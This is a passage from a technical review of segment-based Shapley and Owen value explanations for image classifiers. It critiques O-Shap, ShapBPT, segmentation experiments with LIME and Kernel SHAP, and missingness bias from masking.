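Twenty participants ranked four explanations for each of four photographs by how well each explanation helped them understand ResNet50's prediction. They did not see the methods' names. ShapBPT, LIME and the axis-aligned tree all had a budget of 1,000.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank | p-value against ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 | 0.079 |
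| LIME | 10% | 2.56 | 0.092 |
| axis-aligned tree | 6% | 3.24 | 0.000081 |

At the usual 5% level, only ShapBPT's lead over the axis-aligned tree is significant. The overall test for any difference among the four methods gave a statistic of 19.56 (p = 0.0002). Treating the 80 rankings as independent would give a statistic of about 51, so the researchers probably took the safer approach of combining each person's four rankings first.

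Participants said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, clean maps, so they were judging how the maps look. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary and plan a larger one.

### O-Shap: from edges to outputs

Zhou and colleagues criticise hierarchies that rely on colour and position, because these can join unrelated regions or split an object. O-Shap starts with Canny edge detection, which blurs the image slightly, measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel, and thins the sharpest changes into lines. Changes above the 90th percentile count as edges, and those between the 75th and 90th percentiles count only if they connect to a stronger edge. O-Shap then thickens the lines to close small gaps, and each enclosed area becomes a segment.

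The explainer then runs the model on each segment alone, with the rest of the image set to a mean value. The distance between two neighbouring segments is the difference between their outputs,

$$w_{ij} = |f(G_i) - f(G_j)|.$$

It merges neighbours with similar outputs into larger segments, runs the model on those, and repeats the process until the whole image is one segment, usually after four or five levels. It then computes Owen values down this hierarchy.

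The published merging rule is incomplete. It selects the grouping with the smallest total difference over merged pairs, but merging nothing gives a total of zero, the lowest possible. Zhou and colleagues mention a threshold but don't give its value.

In the goldfish picture, the rule first joins the upper and lower water, since each has an output of 0 on its own. The head alone gives 0.2 and the tail alone gives 0.1. The tail differs by 0.1 from both the head and the water, so the rule does not favor joining it to the head over joining it to the water. If the model responded only to the head and tail together, each would give 0 alone, and every difference would be zero.

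The rule fails here because two parts can have similar outputs without working together. The interaction measure that HEDGE uses for text would avoid this. It is 0.2 for the head and tail and zero for the tail and water, so the fish would stay in one piece. It would require an extra run for every pair of neighbours.

### Does a region keep the label of its parts?

Zhou and colleagues require the hierarchy to have the positive T-property, which means that if the model recognises a category in a segment, it must also recognise it in every larger segment that contains it. For example, if a dog's face alone gets the label "dog", so must the larger segments that contain the face. Axis-aligned trees do not guarantee this, because a rectangle may surround the face with clutter that lowers the model's output.

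Their proof that O-Shap does guarantee it relies on the explainer merging only segments with similar outputs. If one segment's output is above the threshold for a positive label, the outputs of the segments merged with it are at least close to the threshold. The merged segment's output is the average of its parts' outputs, so it must also be high.

The averaging step assumes something about the model that need not hold for neural networks. In the goldfish picture, the head and tail score an average of 0.15 separately but 0.5 together. That error is harmless because the output rises, but in other cases the output can fall. Suppose a classifier scores a picture of a bicycle for "unicycle", and each of two neighbouring segments contains one wheel and half the frame. Each segment might score 0.9 alone, while the two together score 0.1. O-Shap would merge them at once because their individual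 scores are identical, and this would violate the property.

The argument also fails near the top of the tree, even for a model that does average. Merging continues until only one segment remains, so the explainer must eventually join an object to a background with a very different output. If the dog scores 0.9 and the background 0, the average is 0.45, which counts as negative at a threshold of 0.5. Every hierarchy has the complete image at the top, so if the model recognises a category in some segment but not in the complete image, no hierarchy that contains this segment can have the property.

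### The case against the dummy axiom

Zhou and colleagues also argue that two of Shapley's axioms are unsuitable for images. They write that a pixel in a convolutional network may have no effect while its neighbours are visible, even though the network depends on the group as a whole. They conclude that the dummy axiom wrongly gives all these pixels a score near zero.

But a pixel that is redundant only while its neighbours are visible is not a dummy, because a dummy makes no difference to any coalition, including those in which its neighbours are hidden. In the earlier model that requires any two of three features, each feature is redundant when the other two are visible, yet its Shapley value is 1/3. A group made up entirely of dummies cannot matter, because if adding its pixels one at a time never changes the output, adding all of them does not change it.

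They object to symmetry on the grounds that two pixels in a photograph almost never make the same difference to every coalition. That may well be true, but symmetry requires equal scores only for pixels that do, so the scores of other pixels can differ.

To replace these axioms, Zhou and colleagues propose versions for groups, and state that only the Owen value satisfies them together with efficiency and linearity. As written, however, the Owen value satisfies neither of the new axioms:

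- Group dummy gives every member zero if the group as a whole never makes a difference to the other groups. Suppose one pixel always adds 0.3 to the output and another in its group always subtracts 0.3. The group makes no difference, but the pixels' Owen values are 0.3 and −0.3.
- Group symmetry gives two members equal scores if they make the same difference to every coalition inside their group. Suppose the model needs pixel $a$ together with a pixel from another group, and ignores $a$'s partner $b$. Inside the group, $a$ and $b$ both add nothing, but their Owen values are 1/2 and 0.

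The list also lacks Owen's requirement that groups that make the same difference get the same total. Owen's 1977 theorem still holds, but it uses different axioms.

### O-Shap's results

The main test used a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet-S50.

| Method | Energy on target | Overlap (IoU) | Bounding box | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.566 | 0.278 | **0.615** | 0.402 | 0.559 |
| GradSHAP | 0.504 | 0.165 | 0.390 | 0.308 | 0.503 |
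| Integrated Gradients | 0.503 | 0.142 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.503 |
| Occlusion | 0.470 | 0.179 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.491 |
| RISE | 0.265 | 0.130 | 0.373 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| h-Shap | 0.478 | 0.225 | 0.494 | 0.411 | 0.573 |
| O-Shap | **0.569** | **0.338** | 0.471 | **0.417** | **0.587** |

O-Shap clearly leads in overlap with the outlined object, but its leads in energy (the share of the heatmap that falls on the target) and F1 are very small. It comes third, behind SHAP and h-Shap, on the bounding-box measure, which compares the map with a rectangle around the object. A map that follows an outline closely leaves the corners of the rectangle empty, which may explain part of the gap.

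Zhou and colleagues also list a test that perturbs the image and tracks the model's predictions, but the table has no column for it, so the table gives little evidence about what the network uses. The table also omits the Owen value with axis-aligned or SLIC segments, the comparison that would isolate the benefit of O-Shap's hierarchy. For that comparison, they show example heatmaps, in which O-Shap's follow the objects more closely.

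The other tests of O-Shap have the same weakness. On brain scans, SHAP's scores were scattered while O-Shap's were concentrated on the tumour, but the classifier may have used other parts of the scan. On tabular census data, the correlations between O-Shap's scores resembled the correlations between the features themselves. This may not be a strength, because a model can use one of two correlated features and ignore the other.

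The runtimes, in seconds per image, are as follows.

| Network and image size | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 224 × 224 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 2.36 |
| ResNet50, 224 × 224 | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |
| ResNet101, 224 × 224 | 4.11 | 0.48 | 2.55 |
| ResNet50, 32 × 32 | 1.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| ResNet50, 256 × 256 | 4.19 | 0.50 | 3.19 |

O-Shap is faster than SHAP on the larger networks, but h-Shap is about five times faster still. In Zhou and colleagues' measurements, O-Shap's time grows faster with image size than SHAP's. From the smallest images to the largest, the number of pixels rises 64-fold, SHAP's time 2.6-fold and O-Shap's tenfold. (The text gives O-Shap 0.62 seconds for the smallest size, which would make its increase fivefold.) These results contradict the researchers' description of SHAP's time as growing exponentially with the number of pixels and O-Shap's as growing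 much more slowly. SHAP's modest growth means that they ran a sampling version, since an exact one would never finish.

The timed version of O-Shap cannot have computed exact scores for pixels either. Zhou and colleagues put the number of evaluations at about $2^{Ln}$ for $L$ levels with $n$ parts each. With five balanced levels, a 224 by 224 image needs about nine parts per level, and so roughly $10^{13}$ evaluations. The timed version finishes in 2.5 seconds, so it must stop at much larger segments or approximate the scores in some other way. It also seems to run the network rarely, because its running time rises by only 8% from ResNet18 to ResNet101, while the time for Occlusion, which hides one patch after another, more than triples.

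### Colour or outputs

Both methods save model runs by giving every pixel in a region they have not split further the same score, which works well if the pixels' true scores are similar. Rashid and colleagues expect this in areas of similar colour and coherent shape. O-Shap uses more direct evidence, since the model's output for a segment alone, minus its output for the masked image, is one of the marginal contributions averaged in the segment's score. But the contributions measured with other parts of the image visible may be very different.

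Both methods can fail on an image of a flatfish on sand. The fish matches the sand in colour, so ShapBPT may merge parts of it with the seabed. If the network recognises the fish only by its complete outline, its output is near zero for each fragment alone, as it is for sand, so O-Shap cannot distinguish the fragments from the sand. A red ball on a red carpet is easier for O-Shap if the edge detector finds the ball's border and the network recognises the ball on its own.

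A colour tree is also the same for every model and class, so a user can compare two classifiers, or the scores for "goldfish" and "shark", on identical regions. O-Shap's tree depends on the output it explains, so two classes may have different regions and different games. Zhou and colleagues keep linearity among their axioms, but it therefore holds only if the user fixes one hierarchy for all outputs. Otherwise, the scores for two outputs need not add up to the scores for their sum.

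Segment Anything could supply regions that follow objects more closely than colour-based regions do, but its masks overlap and do not form a tree. As future work, Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the masks onto the image from largest to smallest, so that each pixel ends up in one region, and then merging neighbouring regions step by step to build the tree.

Both studies explained ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50, but neither compared its hierarchy with the other's. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that the scores depend strongly on the hierarchy. Their package can run the colour tree and the axis-aligned tree on the same image with the same budget, so a user can at least see where the two maps differ.

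## How much the choice of segments changes the explanation: experiments from 2019 to 2026

One explainer may do better than another because of its segments, masking, sampling or formula. An experiment can isolate the effect of the segments by changing only them and keeping the model and explainer the same. Rashid and colleagues did this when they compared their colour tree with the axis-aligned one. Most other experiments of this kind use LIME with fixed segments.

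### What carries over from LIME to Shapley scores

Kernel SHAP can use the same players and masking as LIME, so many problems with segments affect both. For example, neither explainer can separate a parasite from healthy tissue in the same superpixel.

Results that depend on LIME's weights may not carry over to Shapley values. With Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, for example, cutting a shape into more pieces can lower its total LIME score but not its total Shapley value.

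A common test of LIME is also unsuitable for Shapley values. It uses $R^2$ to measure how well the fitted linear model reproduces the outputs for the masked copies, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even exact Shapley values can score low on this test, because a sum of separate scores cannot reproduce interactions between regions. In the goldfish picture, they reach an $R^2$ of only 0.42 over the eight coalitions.

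### Parasites in blood cells

Schallner and colleagues trained a ResNet50 network to detect malaria in images of blood cells, and it reached a test accuracy of 96%. They chose 100 images that each contained a single sign of infection, and the network classified 85 of them correctly. For these 85, they used intersection over union to measure how much LIME's highest-scoring superpixel overlapped with the area that a person had marked as most relevant.

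| Segmentation | Average overlap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact Watershed | 0.98 | 0.006 |

Schallner and colleagues tuned every version except the default Quickshift to maximise this same overlap and do not mention using separate images for tuning. The table therefore shows how closely each algorithm can match the marked areas, not what a user should expect on new images. Tuning raised Quickshift's overlap by 0.37, while the best and worst tuned algorithms differ by only 0.12.

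The size of the superpixels may explain much of this. A superpixel that contains the whole parasite but is twice as large has an overlap of 0.5, even though LIME has picked the right place. Tuning can fix this by making the superpixels about as large as the parasites.

The best scores are surprisingly high for a comparison between a single superpixel and an area marked by hand. This may be because the calculation also counted background pixels outside both areas as agreement. In an image of 10,000 pixels, two areas of 100 pixels each that do not overlap would then score 0.98, and small superpixels would score well wherever they were. The study does not give enough detail to tell whether this happened.

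The marked areas also reflect a person's judgement of what matters, which may differ from what the network uses. Schallner and colleagues expect Compact Watershed's small, even regions to work less well when the relevant features are large and irregular, so they do not recommend it for every task.

### A network with a known answer

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided this problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they knew which pixels it used. Designing only the data would not have been enough, because a network trained on that data can rely on unexpected pixels. In one of their examples, a trained network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image and relying on those near the edge.

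The hand-built network receives images of coloured patches on a plain background. It counts the pixels of each colour and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in a patch matters equally. Zhang and colleagues compared LIME's maps with the correct answer using a version of the F1 score for continuous values, and set a minimum score for passing.

Whether LIME passed depended on the segmentation. It failed at a minimum of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's algorithm and at 0.6 with Quickshift, but passed at both levels with Segment Anything masks.

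The same would happen with Shapley values if a region crossed the edge of a patch. If a region of 100 pixels includes 30 from a patch, the explainer spreads the credit for those 30 over all 100, and more model runs will not correct this. The task favours Segment Anything, though, because the correct answer is always a whole object. If a network used only a dog's ear, a mask of the entire dog would also spread the credit too widely.

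Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check insertion and deletion tests. They built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that reacts to them unpredictably, as a trained network may react to masked images. They ranked several explanation methods with each test and compared the results with the correct ranking. The rank correlation for insertion was 0.42 with the first version and 0.02 with the second. For deletion, it fell from 0.61 to 0.47. Insertion scores are therefore weak evidence when the masked images look very different from the training data.

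### Text boxes and superpixels on scanned documents

Superpixel algorithms group pixels of similar colour, but a scanned page is mostly dark text on a light background. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues tested whether LIME works better with regions that follow the layout of the page. They trained a ResNet-50 network on RVL-CDIP, which contains 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confuses.

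The researchers compared Quickshift and SLIC with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. They also tested a combination that kept the text boxes whole and cut the rest of the page into a grid. LIME blacked out the hidden regions and used between 100 and 8,000 masked copies per explanation.

The table shows the average rank correlation between repeated runs, the fit of LIME's linear model, and the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The last column is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

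| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
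| text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion, and only the 4 × 4 grid gave more consistent results. Quickshift had the second-best deletion score but the worst insertion score. A random ranking would give the same average area in both tests, because both would show the model random selections of regions. Quickshift's scores on the two tests differed by 0.007, which suggests its ranking was hardly better than chance. Its low deletion score probably means only that the network's output falls sharply as soon as a few regions are blacked out.

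The row with a difference of −0.180 is harder to explain. It uses the same text boxes as the best row, plus the rest of the page as one extra region. LIME's scores were still consistent between runs, and the linear model had the best fit of all, but the ranking did worse than chance. Consistency and a good fit therefore do not guarantee that an explanation ranks the regions correctly. The tests may account for part of the change, because they cannot rank the rest of the page when only the text boxes have scores.

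Telnoff and colleagues attribute the 4 × 4 grid's deletion score to its large squares, which mix useful text with irrelevant background. They report this score as 0.389 in their discussion but 0.126 in their table. At 0.126, the grid still scores worse than the superpixels, but by a much smaller margin than at 0.389.

### A shortcut through identification codes

Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry an identification code that is specific to their category. According to earlier research that Telnoff and colleagues cite, networks rely on these codes instead of the rest of the page for 25% to 50% of predictions. Such a network would do worse on documents without the codes. A useful explanation should reveal this shortcut, but the same research found that standard LIME did not.

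Text boxes can expose the shortcut because each code usually has a box to itself. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, it ranked a region containing the code among the top five in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the average rank of that region was about 39, and the lowest was 71.

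The researchers explain that a large superpixel absorbs the code into the background and dilutes its importance. But LIME does not average a region's score over its pixels. If one superpixel contains the whole code, masking it hides the code completely, so its score should include the code's full effect. More likely, the borders cut the code into several pieces, or the scores were too noisy. SLIC's linear model had the poorest fit in the table, and a rank of 71 means the page had at least 71 regions.

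The comparison also favours text boxes, because it includes only documents where the code ranked first with text boxes. Telnoff and colleagues do not report how often the code ranked first with SLIC but not with text boxes. A user who suspects a shortcut can test for it more directly by covering only the code and running the model again.

### The number of regions and their shape

Changing the segmentation algorithm usually changes both the shape and the number of the regions. The documents segmented with text boxes and a grid partly separate these two effects, because the text boxes stay the same while the grid becomes finer. As the grid goes from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10, the agreement between runs falls from 0.84 to 0.62. All three versions with the finer grids are less consistent than SLIC, even though they follow the text.

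The 4 × 4 grid has only 16 segments and ignores the layout, yet it gives the most consistent scores. This suggests that the number of segments matters more for consistency than how well they match the document's structure, which Telnoff and colleagues emphasise. They also found that, across individual pages, agreement between runs tended to fall as the number of segments rose.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an explainer makes $N$ masked copies, hides each of $d$ regions with probability 1/2, and fits a linear model without special weights. The random error in each score is roughly

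$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N-d}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the errors that the linear model leaves. Let $\sigma$ be 0.1 and $N$ be 1,000, and suppose the scores add up to 0.8. With 16 regions, the average score is 0.05 and the error is about 0.006, so repeated runs should mostly agree. With 300 regions, the average score is 0.003 and the error is about 0.008. Most of the ranking would then be noise. Kernel SHAP's weights change the formula, but it has the same difficulty when many small scores have to come from a limited number of runs.

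These agreement scores are for fixed segments, but noise in an image can also move the segment borders. Hryniewska and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to ten images of handwritten digits. They compared k-means superpixels with their own method, for which a person had outlined the digit. The two methods gave similar results with little noise, but under strong noise LIME's explanations changed less when the outline stayed fixed. The network was very small and the digits were simple, so this is limited evidence about photographs.

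### Segments compared with attribution methods

To isolate the effect of shape, an experiment has to keep the number of regions the same. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared a 7 × 7 grid of squares with SLIC set to 49 superpixels. They combined these regions with five ways of calculating scores, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE, and several ways of choosing the masked copies. They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, which took nearly a billion model runs.

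They measured quality by hiding pixels in order of their scores. Hiding the least important pixels first gives one curve, hiding the most important first gives another, and the area between the curves is the measure of quality. The table gives the averages in percentage points. In the smoothed versions, each pixel receives a weighted average of the scores of nearby regions, so the map has no sharp borders.

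| Regions | LIME | Kernel SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| SLIC | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| grid, smoothed | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, smoothed | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

In these averages, the shape of the regions mattered more than the method of calculation. Replacing squares with superpixels raised the result for Kernel SHAP by 2.9 points, while the three methods differed by at most 1.2 points when they used the same regions. Smoothing the grid closed much of the gap between squares and superpixels, so some of SLIC's advantage may come from avoiding sharp, arbitrary borders.

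The number of masked copies had a still larger effect. With random masks, Kernel SHAP's average rose from 6.8 points with 50 copies to 22.3 with 400 and 24.0 with several thousand. The method of calculation also mattered much more with only 50 copies, when RISE reached 16.0. LIME and Kernel SHAP must estimate 49 scores and a constant, so 50 copies leave no extra data to average out errors. For each region, RISE only averages the outputs from copies in which that region is visible. The conclusion that the method of calculation hardly matters holds only when the number of copies is well above the number of regions.

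This is also one of the few controlled comparisons that include Kernel SHAP, although its Kernel SHAP scores may not be close to true Shapley values. In the printed formula, Pihlgren and Främling multiply both sides of the regression by Kernel SHAP's weight, which squares the weight when the fit squares the errors. Multiplying by the square root of the weight would give the intended weights.

### When segments only average a finished map

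One study seems to contradict these results. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with gradient maps, which show how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. They averaged the map within each superpixel to reduce noise and found that the choice of superpixel algorithm had little effect. They based this finding on example images, which all looked clearer than the original map.

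Their method uses segments only to group the network's gradients for averaging. It never masks a superpixel, so the gradients are the same whatever the segmentation. If the segmentation moves an object's border by a few pixels, a few gradients go into a different average. In LIME or Kernel SHAP, the same shift changes the masked images and therefore the outputs from which the explainer calculates the scores.

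The averaged map therefore resembles a summed group score. A masking explainer computes merged scores, which, unlike summed scores, depend on how the rest of the image is divided.

The choice of regions mattered when Gong and colleagues compared superpixels with squares and random groups of pixels, using the same number of groups on 200 ImageNet images. For the simplest gradient map, the insertion areas were 62.9% with superpixels, 58.0% with squares and 42.9% with random groups. The deletion areas, where lower is better, were 13.8%, 21.4% and 23.0%. Their claim of a small effect therefore applies only to the choice among reasonable superpixel algorithms.

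They could also use far more groups than is practical for a masking explainer, because averaging takes no extra model runs, however many groups there are. In their tests, 1,000 to 2,000 groups balanced the maps' stability and accuracy well, while much larger superpixels made both worse.

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, found that the better segmentation can depend on the test. They clustered a network's internal activations to form segments of pixels that the network processes similarly, then averaged several kinds of heatmap over either these segments or SLIC superpixels.

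For layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network, SLIC did better when the researchers hid the least important regions first, with an area under the curve of 69.3%, compared with 61.3% for the activation-based segments. But the activation-based segments were much better at locating birds in photographs. They raised the share of images with at least 70% overlap from 24.0% to 33.0%, while SLIC lowered it to 12.5%.

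Boubekki and colleagues also searched for the order of hiding segments that would give the best curve. In one photograph, the order they found hid the bird first, and the network still recognised the bird's outline in the background. An explanation that ranked the bird last would therefore have scored very well on the test. A high score does not always mean that the segments or their ranking describe the object's importance in the original image.

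### Direct tests with Shapley values

Direct tests on images remain rare. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) covers a simpler case where the players are stretches of time. It compares eight ways of dividing a series and finds that the number of segments matters more than the method. Segments of equal length did at least as well as the alternatives and took less computation. But most of the other methods produced very similar segments, so this was not a strong test of whether segment shape matters.

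One of its datasets did have very uneven segments, and adjusting each score for the segment's length improved the results. A long segment can have a high total even if each moment in it contributes little. Suppose a segment of 90 time steps scores 0.6 and one of 10 scores 0.4. The long segment ranks first by its total, but the short one has six times as much credit per step. The same problem arises when a heatmap gives every pixel in a superpixel the region's full score. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), another method for time series, reports that changing the minimum segment length had little effect, but only in a small test on one dataset.

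The closest test on images comes from Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*. Their network outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in three-dimensional CT scans, and they used Kernel SHAP to explain its output for eight scans. They tried three kinds of players: whole organs, regular blocks of tissue, and the same blocks cut at organ borders. There were about nine organs but several hundred blocks, so comparing organs with blocks changes both the number and the shape of the players.

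The researchers allowed 1,000 coalitions for the organs and 2,000 for the blocks. Nine organs form 512 coalitions, so an exact calculation would have needed fewer runs than the sampling. Explaining each scan took about one hour with organs, two and a half with regular blocks, and two with the divided blocks.

To compare the players, the researchers removed them in two orders, highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, and measured the average gap between the two resulting curves. They rescaled each curve so that the complete scan scored 1 and the fully masked scan scored 0, and they repeated the comparison for several value functions.

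| Value function | Organs | Regular blocks | Divided blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| support for the original outline | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| overlap with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| tissue wrongly added to the outline | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks had the largest gap in the first two rows, but divided blocks did best in the third. The third result is hard to interpret because Brioso and colleagues define the area they examine as part of the network's original outline, so no tissue inside it could count as an addition. Their results are not zero, so they must have used a larger area than the one they describe.

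They also caution against treating the regular blocks' high scores as proof of better explanations. A regular block may contain the lymph node that the network is outlining. Masking that block removes the target, so the overlap falls sharply and the gap between the curves grows. A doctor then learns only that the network needs the lymph node in the image to outline it. An organ-based explanation may have a smaller gap but show which surrounding tissue the network uses. Because the test removes different regions under each segmentation, the size of the gap alone cannot show which segmentation is better.

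## Whether grouped explanations match the model

A grouped explanation can be correct in three senses. Its scores can be the true Shapley values of the chosen groups, approximate the scores that single pixels or tokens would get, or show what the model uses when it processes the unmasked input. An explainer that evaluates every coalition of 14 superpixels computes the true Shapley values of those groups, but its heatmap may still be wrong in the other two senses.

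### Lost detail

An explainer that groups pixels runs the model only on images in which each group is either entirely visible or entirely masked, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) sets out formally. Two models that give the same outputs on those images therefore get the same explanation, no matter how much their outputs differ on other images.

Suppose a model outputs 1 for a complete image and 0 when a region of 100 pixels is masked, and the pixels outside the region don't affect the output. The region's score is 1, but the model could be using the region in different ways.

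| How the model uses the region | Region's score | Shapley values of its pixels |
|---|---|---|
| reads a single pixel | 1 | 1 for that pixel, 0 for the other 99 |
| averages all 100 pixels | 1 | 1/100 each |
| needs all 100 pixels together | 1 | 1/100 each |
| adds 0.06 for each of 50 pixels, subtracts 0.04 for each of the rest | 1 | 0.06 and −0.04 |

When a heatmap spreads a score of 1 evenly over a group of 100 pixels, each pixel gets 0.01. If the model uses only one of those pixels, 99% of the credit goes to pixels that don't affect the output. If the model averages the pixels or needs all of them, the even scores are exactly right. But masking one pixel would lower the output by 0.01 if the model averages them and by 1 if it needs them all, and a reader can't tell from the heatmap which is the case.

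The explainer has to divide the region to settle this. If one pixel is enough for an output of 1, the explainer can find it in seven runs by showing the model half of the remaining pixels each time.

Averaging can also make explanations look more reliable than they are. Gong and colleagues trained networks on separate parts of a dataset and found that their gradient maps agreed much better after averaging within superpixels. Averaging is useful for studying what networks in general learn from the data, but it hides a real difference if two networks rely on different pixels in the same region. Its effect on faithfulness tests was mixed. For integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the image, averaging improved the insertion area from 60.5% to 64.4% but worsened the deletion area from 11.3% to 13.4%.

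### Effects that cancel out

Suppose a region of a skin photograph contains a mole, which always raises the probability of "malignant" by 0.4, and a sticking plaster, which always lowers it by 0.4. The two effects cancel, so the heatmap leaves the region blank, and a doctor would conclude that the model ignores the mole.

Partial cancellation is harder to notice. If the plaster lowers the probability by only 0.3, the region scores 0.1 and ranks below a patch of ordinary skin that scores 0.15.

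A user can check for cancellation by cutting each region in two and running the model on each half with everything else masked. For 50 regions, this takes 100 runs. Another 100 runs, each masking only one half, would reveal halves whose effects depend on their surroundings. The check can still miss cancellation if the cut runs through both the mole and the plaster.

### Masked images as unfamiliar inputs

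Even exact scores for single pixels depend on how the model reacts to masked images, which it may never have seen in training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tracked the predictions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer.

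Blacking out patches pushed ResNet-50's predictions towards a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image black, most of its new predictions had little to do with the picture. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the black squares themselves must have influenced the network.

Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so with many players of equal size, about three quarters of the weight in a score goes to images with more than a quarter of the area masked.

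Jain and colleagues measured how this affects LIME. They explained each prediction with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones. They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. Removing the patches chosen by ResNet-50's own explanations changed its predictions no more often than removing patches chosen at random or by explanations of a different network. Kernel SHAP would work from the same distorted outputs if it used the same patches and fill.

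Superpixels did not remove the bias; the results were similar when the researchers cut images into more than 130 SLIC superpixels and removed 50 of them. The bias was smaller for very large square patches, so coarse groups may have an advantage, though they lose more detail. Blurring the hidden regions also reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise a completely blurred image, so the blur had not removed all the evidence.

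Two remedies worked better. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of their patches missing made its own explanations clearly better than random ones, but the retrained network is a new model, and its explanations may not apply to the original. The other remedy was to remove the hidden patches' tokens from the vision transformer. The transformer often kept its prediction after losing large parts of the image, and its own explanations outperformed all the alternatives.

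Removing tokens is less precise with superpixels. Jain and colleagues drop every token that a hidden superpixel touches. When two neighbouring superpixels share a token, hiding one also removes part of the other, so the players are not fully separate.

### Outlines that carry information

A mask that follows an object exactly leaves a hole in its shape. A network may recognise this silhouette, as one did with a bird in experiments by Boubekki and colleagues.

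Suppose a picture has two players, a goldfish and the water. The classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.8 for the complete picture and for the fish alone, and 0 for a completely grey picture. If it ignored silhouettes, it would also give 0 for the water alone, and the scores would be 0.8 for the fish and 0 for the water. But if it recognises the fish-shaped hole in the water with a probability of 0.5, the scores become

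$$\phi_{\text{fish}} = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.5) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_{\text{water}} = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0.8) = 0.25.$$

The water gets almost a third of the credit because its edge shows the outline of the fish. An accurate segmentation can make this error worse than square patches would, because square patches hidden in random combinations reveal less about the shape. The error can also occur when the explainer removes tokens from a transformer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, so the gap between them still shows the fish's shape to the nearest patch.

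The choice of groups can also reveal an image's class. In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) study classifiers that make predictions from groups of patches. For a 2025 version, they trained a separate network to guess an image's class from the group masks alone. Its accuracy was 13.4% and 10.7% for groups derived from two gradient-based explanation methods, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. For the groups that their own method learned, it did no better than chance. The same check would be useful for O-Shap, which also builds its regions from the model's outputs.

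### Correcting the outputs

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) try to remove the bias without changing the network or the masking. In their main example, a vision transformer finds a tumour in a complete brain scan but answers "healthy" when the researchers mask irrelevant patches, although the tumour remains visible.

They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of complete images that it assigns to class $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked images, the bias is

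$$\sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If the model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37$. This measure can miss individual errors, because it is zero if masking changes as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour".

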